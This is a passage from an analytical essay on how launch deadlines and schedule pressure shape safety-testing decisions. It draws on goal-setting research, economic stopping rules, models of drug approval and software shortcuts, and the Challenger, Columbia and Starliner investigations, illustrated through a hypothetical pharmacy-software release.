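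The housing goals that the US government set for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are weak evidence that adding a goal for a neglected aim backfires. Ordóñez and colleagues discuss these goals, though for a different purpose. The government wanted the companies to do more for poorer households. One goal, for low-income families and areas, rose from 14% of mortgage purchases in 1997–2000 to at least 20% in 2001–2003. The critics say that such goals pushed the companies into risky, unprofitable loans, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded in 2011 that the housing goals had contributed only marginally to the companies' risky lending.

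### Learning goals for unfamiliar work

Seijts and Latham argue that a performance goal works when people already know how to do the job and mainly need to apply themselves. It can do harm when they don't yet understand the task, because watching the score uses up attention they need for learning, and anxiety about the target can make them switch methods unsystematically. A learning goal avoids this by setting people the task of finding a good method.

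Their main evidence comes from a computer simulation in which participants ran a mobile phone company for thirteen rounds, each representing a year. In every round they made decisions in ten areas, including pricing, advertising and finance. After the eighth round, regional restrictions on competition in the simulated market ended, and strategies that had worked before became less effective. The researchers randomly assigned some participants a target of 21% market share and others the goal of finding and carrying out at least six strategies for increasing it. They told a third group to do its best.

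People with the learning goal achieved almost twice the market share of people with the performance goal, who did no better than the do-your-best group. The learning-goal group also took more time to study the available information, felt more capable of mastering the task and were more committed to their goal. Kanfer and Ackerman (1989) had similarly found that a target for the number of planes to land made US Air Force trainees less effective at a simulated air traffic control task with many rules to learn.

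Safety testing of a new product is only partly a task of this kind. Running a prescription through the program 300 times and grading the results is routine, so a performance goal, such as finishing by a certain day, would suit it. Working out how the program could fail in a busy pharmacy is unfamiliar and complex. No one on the team knows how many kinds of failure there are or which test would expose them. Seijts and Latham want managers to set a learning goal first and add a performance goal once people have the knowledge to reach it. The pharmacy company instead announced a date in January, before the team had learned how the program fails.

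The simulation makes learning goals look more effective than they would be in safety testing in one respect, because participants saw their market share after each round and could tell whether a new strategy was working. A tester who overlooks a fault gets no such feedback until a patient is harmed. Participants who benefited from learning goals also spent more time on analysis, and the test lead has little time to spare with nine days left. She could meet the goal of identifying five ways the program can fail by reporting five misspellings of warfarin, which wouldn't teach anyone much. A company would have to ask for different kinds of failure and have someone outside the team judge whether they are different.

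### Goals and cheating since 2015

Later studies mostly favour learning goals, but they leave large gaps. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) combined laboratory and field studies and found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. Among outcome goals, which Seijts and Latham call performance goals, difficult ones did more ethical damage than easier ones. *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, a summary of the research in Science Trends, singles out goals that bring a large reward for success and nothing for falling just short. A launch date can easily become such a goal if the company gives no credit for a safe program that is ready slightly late.

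*Under Pressure to Achieve?* (2019) reports two experiments with university students that varied both the goal and the tone of the instructions for a task. The way the task was presented changed how much the students cheated. But an experiment in *Managing in the new normal* (2022) found no difference in dishonesty between types of goal setting. Whichever type of goal they had, participants lied more in the second work session than in the first, and the average lying score rose from 0.33 to 0.47. The goals were about equally difficult across the groups, so the experiment didn't test whether harder goals lead to more lying.

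The meta-analyses come from education. According to *Goals, norms, attitudes and self-efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty*, they strongly support the idea that students who aim to master a subject cheat less, while the findings on students who aim to perform well are mixed. *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the links between students' aims and cheating vary with a country's cultural values. Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating* that most results in this field rely on students' own reports of cheating. A student's aim in studying is also very different from a date that management announces to customers.

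This research measures cheating, which people usually know they are doing, so it provides little evidence about whether a goal makes them overlook a hazard. *Motivated to disengage* suggests a link between the two by proposing that high performance goals change people's moral reasoning as well as their desire to succeed. If so, an employee might skip a test and honestly think it was acceptable. *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, last revised June 2026) also reports that knowledge is still limited about which specific components of a goal increase cheating.

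### What deadlines are good for

A separate defence of fixed dates is that people put work off. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) tested this in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* with sixty students who had three weeks to proofread three texts. The students earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had to hand in one text a week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had a single deadline at the end. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays, while those with only the final deadline did worst on both.

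The result is particularly relevant to product testing because the students' job was to find faults. It supports deadlines within the test period, such as a week for warfarin and another for late flags. It gives less support to a launch date, since all the students had to finish within three weeks and those with only that final deadline found the fewest errors. The students also earned more for each error they found, whereas each fault the pharmacy team finds puts its launch date at risk. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) later found in a field experiment that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that these did not appear to increase the share of tasks they completed.

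Tight time limits can speed up familiar work. Latham and Locke (1975) found that logging crews produced more wood per hour when mills bought it on only one or two days a week. The crews knew how to fell trees, and the mills could measure the wood they delivered. But a team still learning how its product fails may respond to a tight limit only by running the easy tests sooner.

A date also forces people to set priorities, which may be the best argument for having one in safety work. Testing has no natural end. The test lead needs about 300 clean repeats to make a 1% miss rate implausible and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%, and no number would rule out a miss altogether. Without a date, a cautious team could keep testing one prescription while pharmacists go on without a program that might catch mistakes they now miss. With a date, the team has to decide that an unexplained warfarin miss matters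 more than a badly worded alert. A date can also push the company to cut the product instead of the tests, for example by leaving warfarin prescriptions out of the first release, but only if managers are willing to change what the release includes.

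## The view that teams knowingly trade testing for speed

Every team stops testing while some risk remains, and its members may know roughly how large that risk is. On the trade-off view, a launch date changes what people gain or lose by waiting, but not what they notice or believe. The test lead has seen the warfarin miss and thinks it could point to a serious fault. She signs because she judges that two or three more weeks of testing are not worth the delay.

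She could be right. Testing usually finds fewer faults as it goes on, because the most common ones show up in the first weeks. Meanwhile, delay keeps costing the company money, and customers lose out too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, treats customers' longer wait for each improvement as a drawback of pausing.

### A rule for when to stop

Suppose the team decides each week whether to go on testing. Let q be its belief that a serious flaw remains, h the chance that a week's testing would find such a flaw, L the loss the flaw would cause after release, and c the cost of a week's delay. A week of testing prevents the loss only if there is a flaw and the team finds it, and the chance of both is q × h. The team should therefore test for another week as long as

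q × h × L > c

If q = 0.2, h = 0.3, L = $100 million and c = $4 million, the first week of testing is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × $100m = $6m. This is more than c, so the team tests. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls, by Bayes' rule, to q(1 − h) / (1 − qh) = 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%.

| Clean weeks so far | Belief that a serious flaw remains | Value of another week | Value to a company that bears half the loss |
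|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $6.0m | $3.0m |
| 1 | 15% | $4.5m | $2.2m |
| 2 | 11% | $3.3m | $1.6m |

After two clean weeks of testing, a third would be worth less than the $4m it costs, so the team ships, even though it knows there is still an 11% chance of a serious flaw, which amounts to an expected loss of about $11m.

If the company bears only half the loss, because injured patients and their insurers pay the rest, the first week of testing is worth only $3m to the company, so it ships at once. Two weeks of testing would have cut the expected loss from $20m to $9.8m. They would have cost about $7.8m on average, since the team pays for the second week only if the first finds nothing. The combined gain to everyone would have been $2.4m, but the company would have paid the whole cost for half the benefit. These sums assume that fixing a flaw is free and that delay costs nobody else anything.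 *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that companies deploying AI agents cut their spending on checks to the minimum feasible as the losses they have to pay for approach zero.

The rule considers only the next week of testing, which works when each clean week makes the next one less valuable. It can mislead when a test produces no results until the end. Suppose the investigation of the warfarin miss takes three weeks and then has a 70% chance of exposing a flaw. It is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × $100m = $14m and costs $12m, so the team should do it. But the first week alone would reveal nothing, so a team following the rule would never start.

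A team that follows the rule should also respond to warning signs. If the warfarin miss raises the team's estimated chance of a serious flaw from 11% to 30%, another week of testing is worth $9m, or $4.5m to a company that bears half the loss. Both figures exceed the cost of waiting. The trade-off view therefore does not easily explain why a team would ignore a strong warning, unless the team bears very little of the loss or a delay would be very expensive for it. The view also assumes that the team estimates the risk honestly. In this example, testing stops being worthwhile to a company that bears the whole loss once q falls below about 13%. A manager who wants to ship can settle on 12% instead of 15%, which makes the decision to stop testing appear economically justified.

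### A reward for meeting the date

A launch date differs from a steady weekly cost because the reward for meeting it disappears the next day. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, model this with a government regulator reviewing a new drug. The regulator is rational but doesn't know how effective or dangerous the drug is. She receives a steady but noisy stream of evidence about how well it works, along with occasional reports of harm, and compares the number of reports with the number she expected. She combines the two kinds of evidence in a running score and approves the drug as soon as the score reaches a set threshold.

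That bar gets lower over time because new evidence teaches her less and less. In the model, her remaining uncertainty about how well the drug works after time t is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is her uncertainty at the start and σ² measures the noise in the evidence. If s is 1 and σ² is 4, the first four weeks reduce her uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, and the next four reduce it only to 0.33.

Carpenter and Grimmer then offer the regulator a bonus, D, if she approves the drug by a set date. The bonus lowers her threshold for approval by δ × D, where δ is the rate at which she discounts the future. When the deadline passes, the threshold jumps back up. She reads the evidence the same way throughout, so only the benefit term changes in Weber and colleagues' formula for risky choices.

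The same thing happens in the pharmacy example if the head of product gains an extra $3m by shipping on 1 May. Just before that date, another week of testing costs $4m plus the lost $3m, more than the $6m it is worth, so the company ships. If the company has already missed the date, even by a day, the week costs only $4m, so it keeps testing, although the evidence is the same.

The model predicts that a bonus leads to faster approvals and to more approvals of drugs the regulator should have rejected. It also predicts a gap in approvals just after the deadline, because a drug that narrowly missed the lowered standard on the last day faces a higher one the next day. US approvals of priority drugs began to follow roughly this pattern after Congress introduced deadlines.

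The size of these effects is hard to foresee. In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations with a deadline at 26 units of time, raising the bonus from 0.5 to 10 cut the expected review time from 75.8 units to 11.4. Wrongful approvals changed sharply when the bonus varied between 11 and 13, but hardly at all when it was much smaller or larger. So a company that raises the stakes of a launch date and sees no increase in errors can't assume that raising them again will be harmless.

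Carpenter and Grimmer's model assumes that a review reveals how good a drug is without improving it, which they recognize as a limitation. In the model, keeping the bonus available for longer increases errors because the standard for approval stays low for longer. This fits product teams badly, since the pharmacy team could use a later date to run its missing tests and fix what it finds. The model also assumes that approval is hard to reverse and that the regulator weighs the evidence perfectly. Carpenter and Grimmer don't claim that deadlines do more harm than good, since patients benefit when good drugs arrive sooner. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals also surge before informal dates that carry no formal bonus, which is a further difficulty for the incentive account.

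### Shortcuts that the manager cannot see

Unlike Carpenter and Grimmer's regulator, who decides alone, an engineer under a tight deadline has to think about what her colleagues will do. In 2001 Robert Austin of Harvard Business School published a model of this problem, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a game between two developers who report to the same manager. Each developer's deadline has a probability p of being unrealistic, and neither knows whether the other's is. A developer with a realistic deadline delivers good work on time. If the deadline is unrealistic, she can either report a delay or take a shortcut, which means deliberately lowering quality in a way the manager can't detect.

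Reporting a delay costs her C in career prospects, but only if her colleague seems to be on schedule. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, which costs each developer Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and Q2 if both do. Austin's model assumes that C is greater than Q2 and Q2 is greater than Q1. Suppose a developer trusts her colleague never to take shortcuts. Reporting a delay then hurts her only if the colleague's deadline is realistic, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A shortcut costs her Q1. She will report the delay if (1 − p) × C is no more than Q1, or in other words if

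p ≥ 1 − Q1/C

With C = 4 and Q1 = 2, the critical probability of an unrealistic deadline is 50%. Below that, developers take a shortcut whenever they get an unrealistic deadline, even though both developers would be better off if neither did, given the penalties Basten and colleagues used. Above it, delays are so common that reporting one carries little stigma. Austin therefore concludes that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines. The usual remedy, adding slack, makes impossible deadlines rarer but gives anyone who still gets one more reason to hide that they can't meet it.

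Honesty above 50% depends on trust. A colleague who takes shortcuts always appears to be on schedule, so a developer who reports a delay always incurs the full C. A shortcut is then the better choice, no matter how common impossible deadlines are. Austin's prediction assumes that the developers settle on the outcome that is better for both, but a team whose members have learned to expect shortcuts from each other may never reach that outcome.

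Basten and colleagues ran the first two experiments on the model, with students from a software development course. In one, 48 students chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut, and their choices affected their pay. In the other, 124 students did short web programming tasks. The critical probability was 50% in both. The last column below shows the number of shortcuts divided by the number of tasks, including tasks with realistic deadlines.

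| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

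Students facing an impossible deadline were less likely to take a shortcut when such deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, but shortcuts did not disappear when half of all deadlines were impossible. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure helps quality under the conditions they studied, but customers have little reason to agree, given the programming results. When 90% of deadlines were impossible, students were less likely to take a shortcut on each one than when 40% were. But they faced so many more of them that they took shortcuts in 36% of all tasks instead of 26%. Basten and colleagues also accept that making nine out of ten deadlines unrealistic might be unworkable for a company, and suggest changing the penalties instead. If C fell from 4 to 2, for example, developers who trusted each other would have no reason to take shortcuts at any level of pressure.

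The experimenters told the students what they would lose by taking a shortcut. The students' choices therefore show that people will knowingly give up quality to seem punctual, but not that hurried developers usually know what they are giving up. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release about Austin's work, describes a team he came across that did know. The developers were installing software in a new factory and had fallen behind. They chose a shortcut that they expected to crash the system eventually, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, and the software failed a few months later, as they had expected. The shutdown cost more than a late installation would have. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, but narrowed attention can't explain the team's choice.

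Austin advises separating the estimate used for planning from the deadline used to motivate developers. The pharmacy company used one public date for both. It could have told customers that the program would take more than twenty weeks, while giving its programmers a fifteen-week target that they could miss without disgrace.

### Releasing early to learn from use

Some companies defend early release by arguing that use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company doesn't expect to predict every problem from theory and must also test systems in the real world. Thousands of pharmacists may be more likely to expose a flaw in a given week than a small test team, which would make h in the stopping rule higher after release. If the company can also fix the flaw quickly, the loss is smaller than L.

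Software suits this approach because a company can write a patch once and send it to every customer. According to the economic model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a larger market therefore gives a company more reason to release a product early with more bugs and fix them later. In the same model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so an early release is not necessarily reckless.

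A recent case gives the argument some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. The case supports a small, closely watched release much more than a full one, because OpenAI could cut off all access as soon as something went wrong.

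The pharmacy company could similarly start with 20 of its 1,000 pharmacies for two weeks. If harm rises in proportion to the number of pharmacies, a flaw would cost at most $2m during the trial instead of $100m. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected harm would be at most $0.4m. If the trial had a 60% chance of exposing the flaw, it would be worth about 0.2 × 0.6 × $100m = $12m, while making the other pharmacies wait would cost up to $8m.

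But the company learns from a trial only if somebody notices the failure. When the program misses a dangerous combination, the pharmacist sees no flag, just as with a safe prescription. If the patient bleeds a week later, the hospital may never connect the bleeding with the program. Repairs can also be slow. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* finds that patching can improve welfare if patches are cheap for customers to install or for the company to develop.

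The argument is weakest when harm is permanent, because a patch that protects the next patient can't undo a fatal bleed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarizes the standard theory of investment, in which waiting becomes more valuable as irreversible mistakes become more harmful, although competition can undermine this. Companies can sometimes reduce the danger by choosing who gets a product first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI system that helps people both attack and defend computer networks. In the model, giving the system to defenders first protects them better than releasing it to everyone or withholding it, and the company sets the length of their head start by weighing that protection against the losses from delay.

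### Telling a trade-off from a failure to notice

If people knowingly trade safety for speed, their private estimates of the risk should be about as high as those of someone with no stake in the date. Before the release, the company could ask the test lead, in confidence, and an outside reviewer who has read the same logs how likely it is that a serious flaw remains. If both say about 20%, the test lead knows the risk she is accepting. If she says 2%, she may have missed something, or the reviewer may be too cautious. One release isn't enough to tell which, but if about twenty of a hundred products that teams rated at 2% turn out to have serious flaws, the teams were underestimating the risk.

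A low estimate of the risk would be evidence against a knowing trade-off, but it wouldn't prove that the team's attention had narrowed. The team might have come to regard such faults as normal. People may also avoid making an estimate. A manager who cancels a test because it might bring bad news can truthfully say she knows of no serious flaw, even though she chose not to find out. Few engineers will put a 20% risk in writing if they think a court might read it.

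The other useful observation is how teams respond to a change in who bears the loss. In the worked example, a company that went from paying half the loss to paying all of it would test for two weeks instead of shipping at once, even though the evidence was the same. A change in the law can't by itself make a team notice a fault it has overlooked.

A change in European Union law will soon provide a rough test of this view. Under the new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and this now includes software and AI, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier ones stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially (Product Law Perspective, 2026). If companies knowingly trade safety for speed, they should test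 the newly covered products for longer, and some may hurry to release products before the change. However, the law may change again too soon to allow a clean comparison. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to revive separate AI liability rules that the Commission withdrew in 2025.

Longer testing by companies that expect to pay more for accidents would not prove the trade-off view either. These companies may also hire extra reviewers, who could lengthen testing by finding more problems. Bearing more of the loss also does not always lead to a later release. *Patching the Cloud* models companies that run software for their customers online and pay a larger share of the cost of defects than traditional software companies do. In the model, they still do best by releasing earlier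 and with more defects than traditional companies, probably because the two kinds of company also differ in other ways.

An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers could give reviewers the same test logs and deadline, and tell half of them that the company will pay for all the harm the product causes and the other half that it will pay for only some. Each reviewer would estimate the risk and then decide whether to release the product. If the two groups made different decisions but gave similar estimates, they would be trading safety against cost. If their estimates also differed, the stakes would have affected what they believed or were willing to say. The researchers could also keep the stakes the same and vary the deadline. If tighter deadlines narrow attention, reviewers with less time should remember fewer of the faults in the logs, even if the researchers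 paid them for every fault they could name.

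## The view that schedule pressure changes what an organization counts as normal

Engineers in a company rarely judge each fault from scratch, as reviewers in an experiment like that would have to. They use test guides, official categories and memories of earlier releases, under which an odd result may already count as acceptable. If schedule pressure has loosened these shared standards over months or years, people deciding on a release can follow the rules and still approve an unsafe product.

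### How exceptions become rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the seal still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights therefore looked normal. Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed NASA's rules.

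Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, explained that engineers often can't work fast enough to meet both the launch dates and the original, cautious safety criteria. He wrote that people then change the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can still certify flights in time.

The pharmacy company could come to accept ten clean repeats in the same way. An unexplained miss in its first product might lead to a week of argument and a written waiver, and nobody might trace any harm to it. If the second product had a similar miss, the engineers might cite the first waiver and settle the matter in an afternoon. Before the third product, someone might write the ten repeats into the test guide, and test leads who joined later would take them for the standard.

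Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more general drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, work takes place within three boundaries. The organization fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways of working to stay away from the second. Both responses tend to move the work closer to the third.

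People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because when a system has several safety checks, skipping one has no visible effect while the others work. A company that makes pharmacy software might test it less because it expects pharmacists to catch any errors it misses, while pharmacists check less carefully because they have the software. Cutting back on either check is reasonable if the other still works.

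Rasmussen's model is hard to test because nobody can measure how far a team is from the third boundary. An investigator can explain an accident by saying that the team drifted across the boundary, and the lack of one by saying that the team hasn't drifted far enough yet.

### When small problems overwhelm a team

An organization can also fail suddenly. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, model a group that faces a stream of interruptions, which are unexpected events that stop people from completing a task or plan. People know how to deal with each one, but doing so takes mental effort, so interruptions can arrive faster than people resolve them. The number pending at time t is

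Pending(t) = Pending(t₀) + ∫ (arrival rate − resolution rate) ds

with the integral running from t₀ to t. Stress depends on how fast people need to work compared with their normal pace:

Stress = (Pending / desired resolution time) / normal resolution rate

Stress is 2 if people want to resolve 20 pending interruptions within a minute but normally resolve ten a minute. Rudolph and Repenning assume that performance follows the Yerkes–Dodson curve, an upside-down U. As stress rises from a low level, people resolve more interruptions per minute, but beyond a certain point they resolve fewer.

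This creates two feedback loops. On the rising side of the curve, a bigger backlog makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog. On the falling side, a bigger backlog makes them work more slowly and make more errors, so the backlog grows further. In one simulation, interruptions arrived at twice the normal rate for one minute, and the group recovered. In another, they arrived at 2.2 times the normal rate for one minute, and the group never recovered, even after arrivals returned to normal.

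For example, suppose the pharmacy team gets eight new problems a day, and the number it resolves depends on how many are waiting in the morning.

| Pending in the morning | Resolved that day | New that day | Pending the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| 16 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

If a faulty update adds eight extra problems one morning, the team starts the day with 16 and the backlog shrinks from then on, but if it adds twelve, the team starts with 20 and falls further behind every day. The tipping point is 18 problems. A tighter deadline lowers it, because people who want to clear the same backlog in half the time are under twice the stress. Halving the desired time would lower it from 18 to 9.

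Rudolph and Repenning began with the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack at another airport had diverted both planes. The KLM crew was close to its legal limit on working hours and faced a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. The captain took off without clearance and hit a Pan Am plane hidden by the cloud. The researchers also discuss the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its crew had seven minutes to identify the plane while also fighting gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun on the ship. Because these cases helped to shape the model, they aren't independent evidence for it.

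The curve comes from experiments in which mice ran through a maze and received electric shocks, and critics doubt that it applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to support it. The model therefore fits the last hours before a release better than a fifteen-week project. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) extends the tipping-point idea to product development, where the delays are much longer.

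Rudolph and Repenning also assume that people discover their errors at once, so a badly handled interruption stays on the list. In safety testing, however, the test lead could wrongly close the warfarin miss without noticing the error, which would shrink her backlog and reduce her stress. An overloaded team can therefore avoid collapse by closing problems on weaker evidence, and if nothing bad follows, it may keep using the weaker standard after the emergency ends.

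### How NASA came to accept falling foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, during launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) covers the decisions behind the accident, including those made about foam over two decades.

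NASA's original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. In 1983 Challenger's tank lost a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp, near where the tank joined the orbiter, which carried the crew. NASA recorded this as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that somebody had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the orbiter, but the launch paperwork contained no record of anyone correcting the cause of the foam loss.

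After another loss of bipod foam in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a real but tolerable threat. Another office closed its anomaly by calling the foam loss "not a safety-of-flight issue", which by NASA's definition meant no threat at all. Both labels required NASA to understand the threat, which it did not. In 1993 managers closed anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family", meaning it resembled what they had seen before.

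On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of bipod foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which damaged insulation where the tank joined a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about. A panel of shuttle managers instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The reporting date later slipped until after Columbia's flight, so NASA planned to fly twice before learning the cause.

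The choice of label mattered because an In-Flight Anomaly could delay a launch, while an action did not have to. Because the October loss was only an action, NASA's rules also did not require managers to raise it at Columbia's readiness review, and the documents from that review don't mention it.

Managers discussed the foam loss on 31 October, at the readiness review for the November flight. The tank's project manager presented reasons why it was safe to fly, two of which were wrong because engineers had changed the bipod ramp's design. NASA's headquarters safety office, which lacked the direct authority that the Challenger commission had recommended, estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The board later found that foam had come off the left bipod ramp on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, or about 10%.

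The presentation also relied on three earlier flights that had lost bipod foam without dangerous damage. Like the pharmacy team's ten clean repeats, three harmless losses are weak evidence of safety. Even if each loss had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three flights survived. Psychologists have since studied this way of reasoning in experiments on near misses.

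However, NASA grounded the whole shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002 after technicians found faults during maintenance on Discovery, although this used up time it badly needed. The board thought NASA had handled those faults well. The same managers, under the same schedule pressure, stopped for an unfamiliar problem but kept flying with a familiar one, which supports the organizational view. Their decisions also fit a knowing trade-off if they had good reason to think the new problem was more dangerous.

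### The countdown to 19 February 2004

NASA needed the time because it had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for further construction if it missed the date. When managers planned the date in 2001, they considered it realistic and assumed they could move it if necessary. By late summer 2002, meeting it would have required ten shuttle flights in less than sixteen months.

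NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004, the target date for launching Node 2 of the space station. The heads of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's administrator every month, and typically more than half of their slides concerned the time left in the Node 2 schedule. They gained days by reducing tests, doing more tasks at once and having people work through holidays. In December 2002 they thought the launch would most probably take place between 19 March and 19 April, but they kept the February target. Columbia's flight was tied to the same schedule even though it wasn't going to the station, because NASA planned to convert the orbiter for station flights as soon as it returned.

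When the board asked whether the date had created undue pressure, various senior managers said it definitely had not. Staff in both programmes described considerable pressure, and some had begun to worry about safety. One suspected that the pressure affected decisions "subconsciously", even though people didn't want it to. Staff found the screensaver funny because they thought nobody could meet the date. The board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the staff.

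### What the Columbia board established and what it inferred

NASA's records from before the Columbia accident show that the agency had a firm target date and no time to spare, and that managers broke with precedent in October 2002 and planned two launches before the foam analysis was due. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board inferred from timing and circumstances that the target had helped cause these decisions. In its formal finding, the board wrote only that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers, including in their decision about the October foam loss. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it says that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia", but the more cautious wording of the finding fits the evidence better.

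NASA had been accepting foam loss since long before 2001, when planners arrived at the February 2004 date, so the date might explain why managers chose a milder label in October 2002, but not why they already thought foam was harmless. Another reason to hurry was that the November flight was going to collect three astronauts from the station, who would exceed the agreed limit of 180 days in space if the flight slipped beyond early December. A manager worried only about the astronauts might have chosen the same label.

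The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could not always tell whether pressure had made people notice less or accept more. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's mission. According to the board, managers were either willing to delay recertifying them or too busy to notice that the deadlines had passed. The first explanation is a knowing trade-off and the second is narrowed attention, but the lapsed certifications are consistent with both.

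The evidence about managers' concerns during the flight is better. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had attended the October review without challenging the case for flying. With Columbia in orbit, she reread that case and e-mailed the head of the shuttle programme that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Ham was also responsible for preparing the next launch, and the board found that most of her questions about the foam strike concerned what it meant for that launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them.

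The e-mail doesn't fit a simple account of normalization, because at least one senior manager could see that the argument for flying was poor. But Ham seems to have treated the weak argument mainly as a problem to fix before the next launch. People can apparently reject the official reason for a belief and still hold the belief, in this case that foam couldn't seriously damage the shuttle.

### Starliner's moving launch dates

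NASA faced a different kind of schedule pressure with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. On 19 February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation and reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

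The investigators found that the programme had kept announcing launch dates and missing them. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that it spent 41 months of a five-year period within six months of a scheduled launch. In their executive summary, the investigators blamed this "persistent proximity to launch" for stress, fatigue, loss of trust and a restrictive approach to reducing risk (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (quoted in NASASpaceflight, 2026).

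Frequent short delays can be worse for testing than one long one. If the pharmacy company postponed its release by a week five times, the test lead would gain five weeks in total. But each time she would have only about a week until the new date, so she might never start the investigation of the warfarin miss, which could take three weeks. Isaacman similarly said that NASA didn't want to repeat past problems by setting "endless target launch dates" that it couldn't meet.

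NASA had also grown used to thruster trouble. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and in his letter Isaacman criticizes the inquiries into those flights because they often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an unexplained anomaly. Tests before the first flight had already shown that the thrusters might face temperatures outside the range Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem. During the mission, some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In 1986, the Challenger commission had criticized NASA for putting a contractor in the same position.

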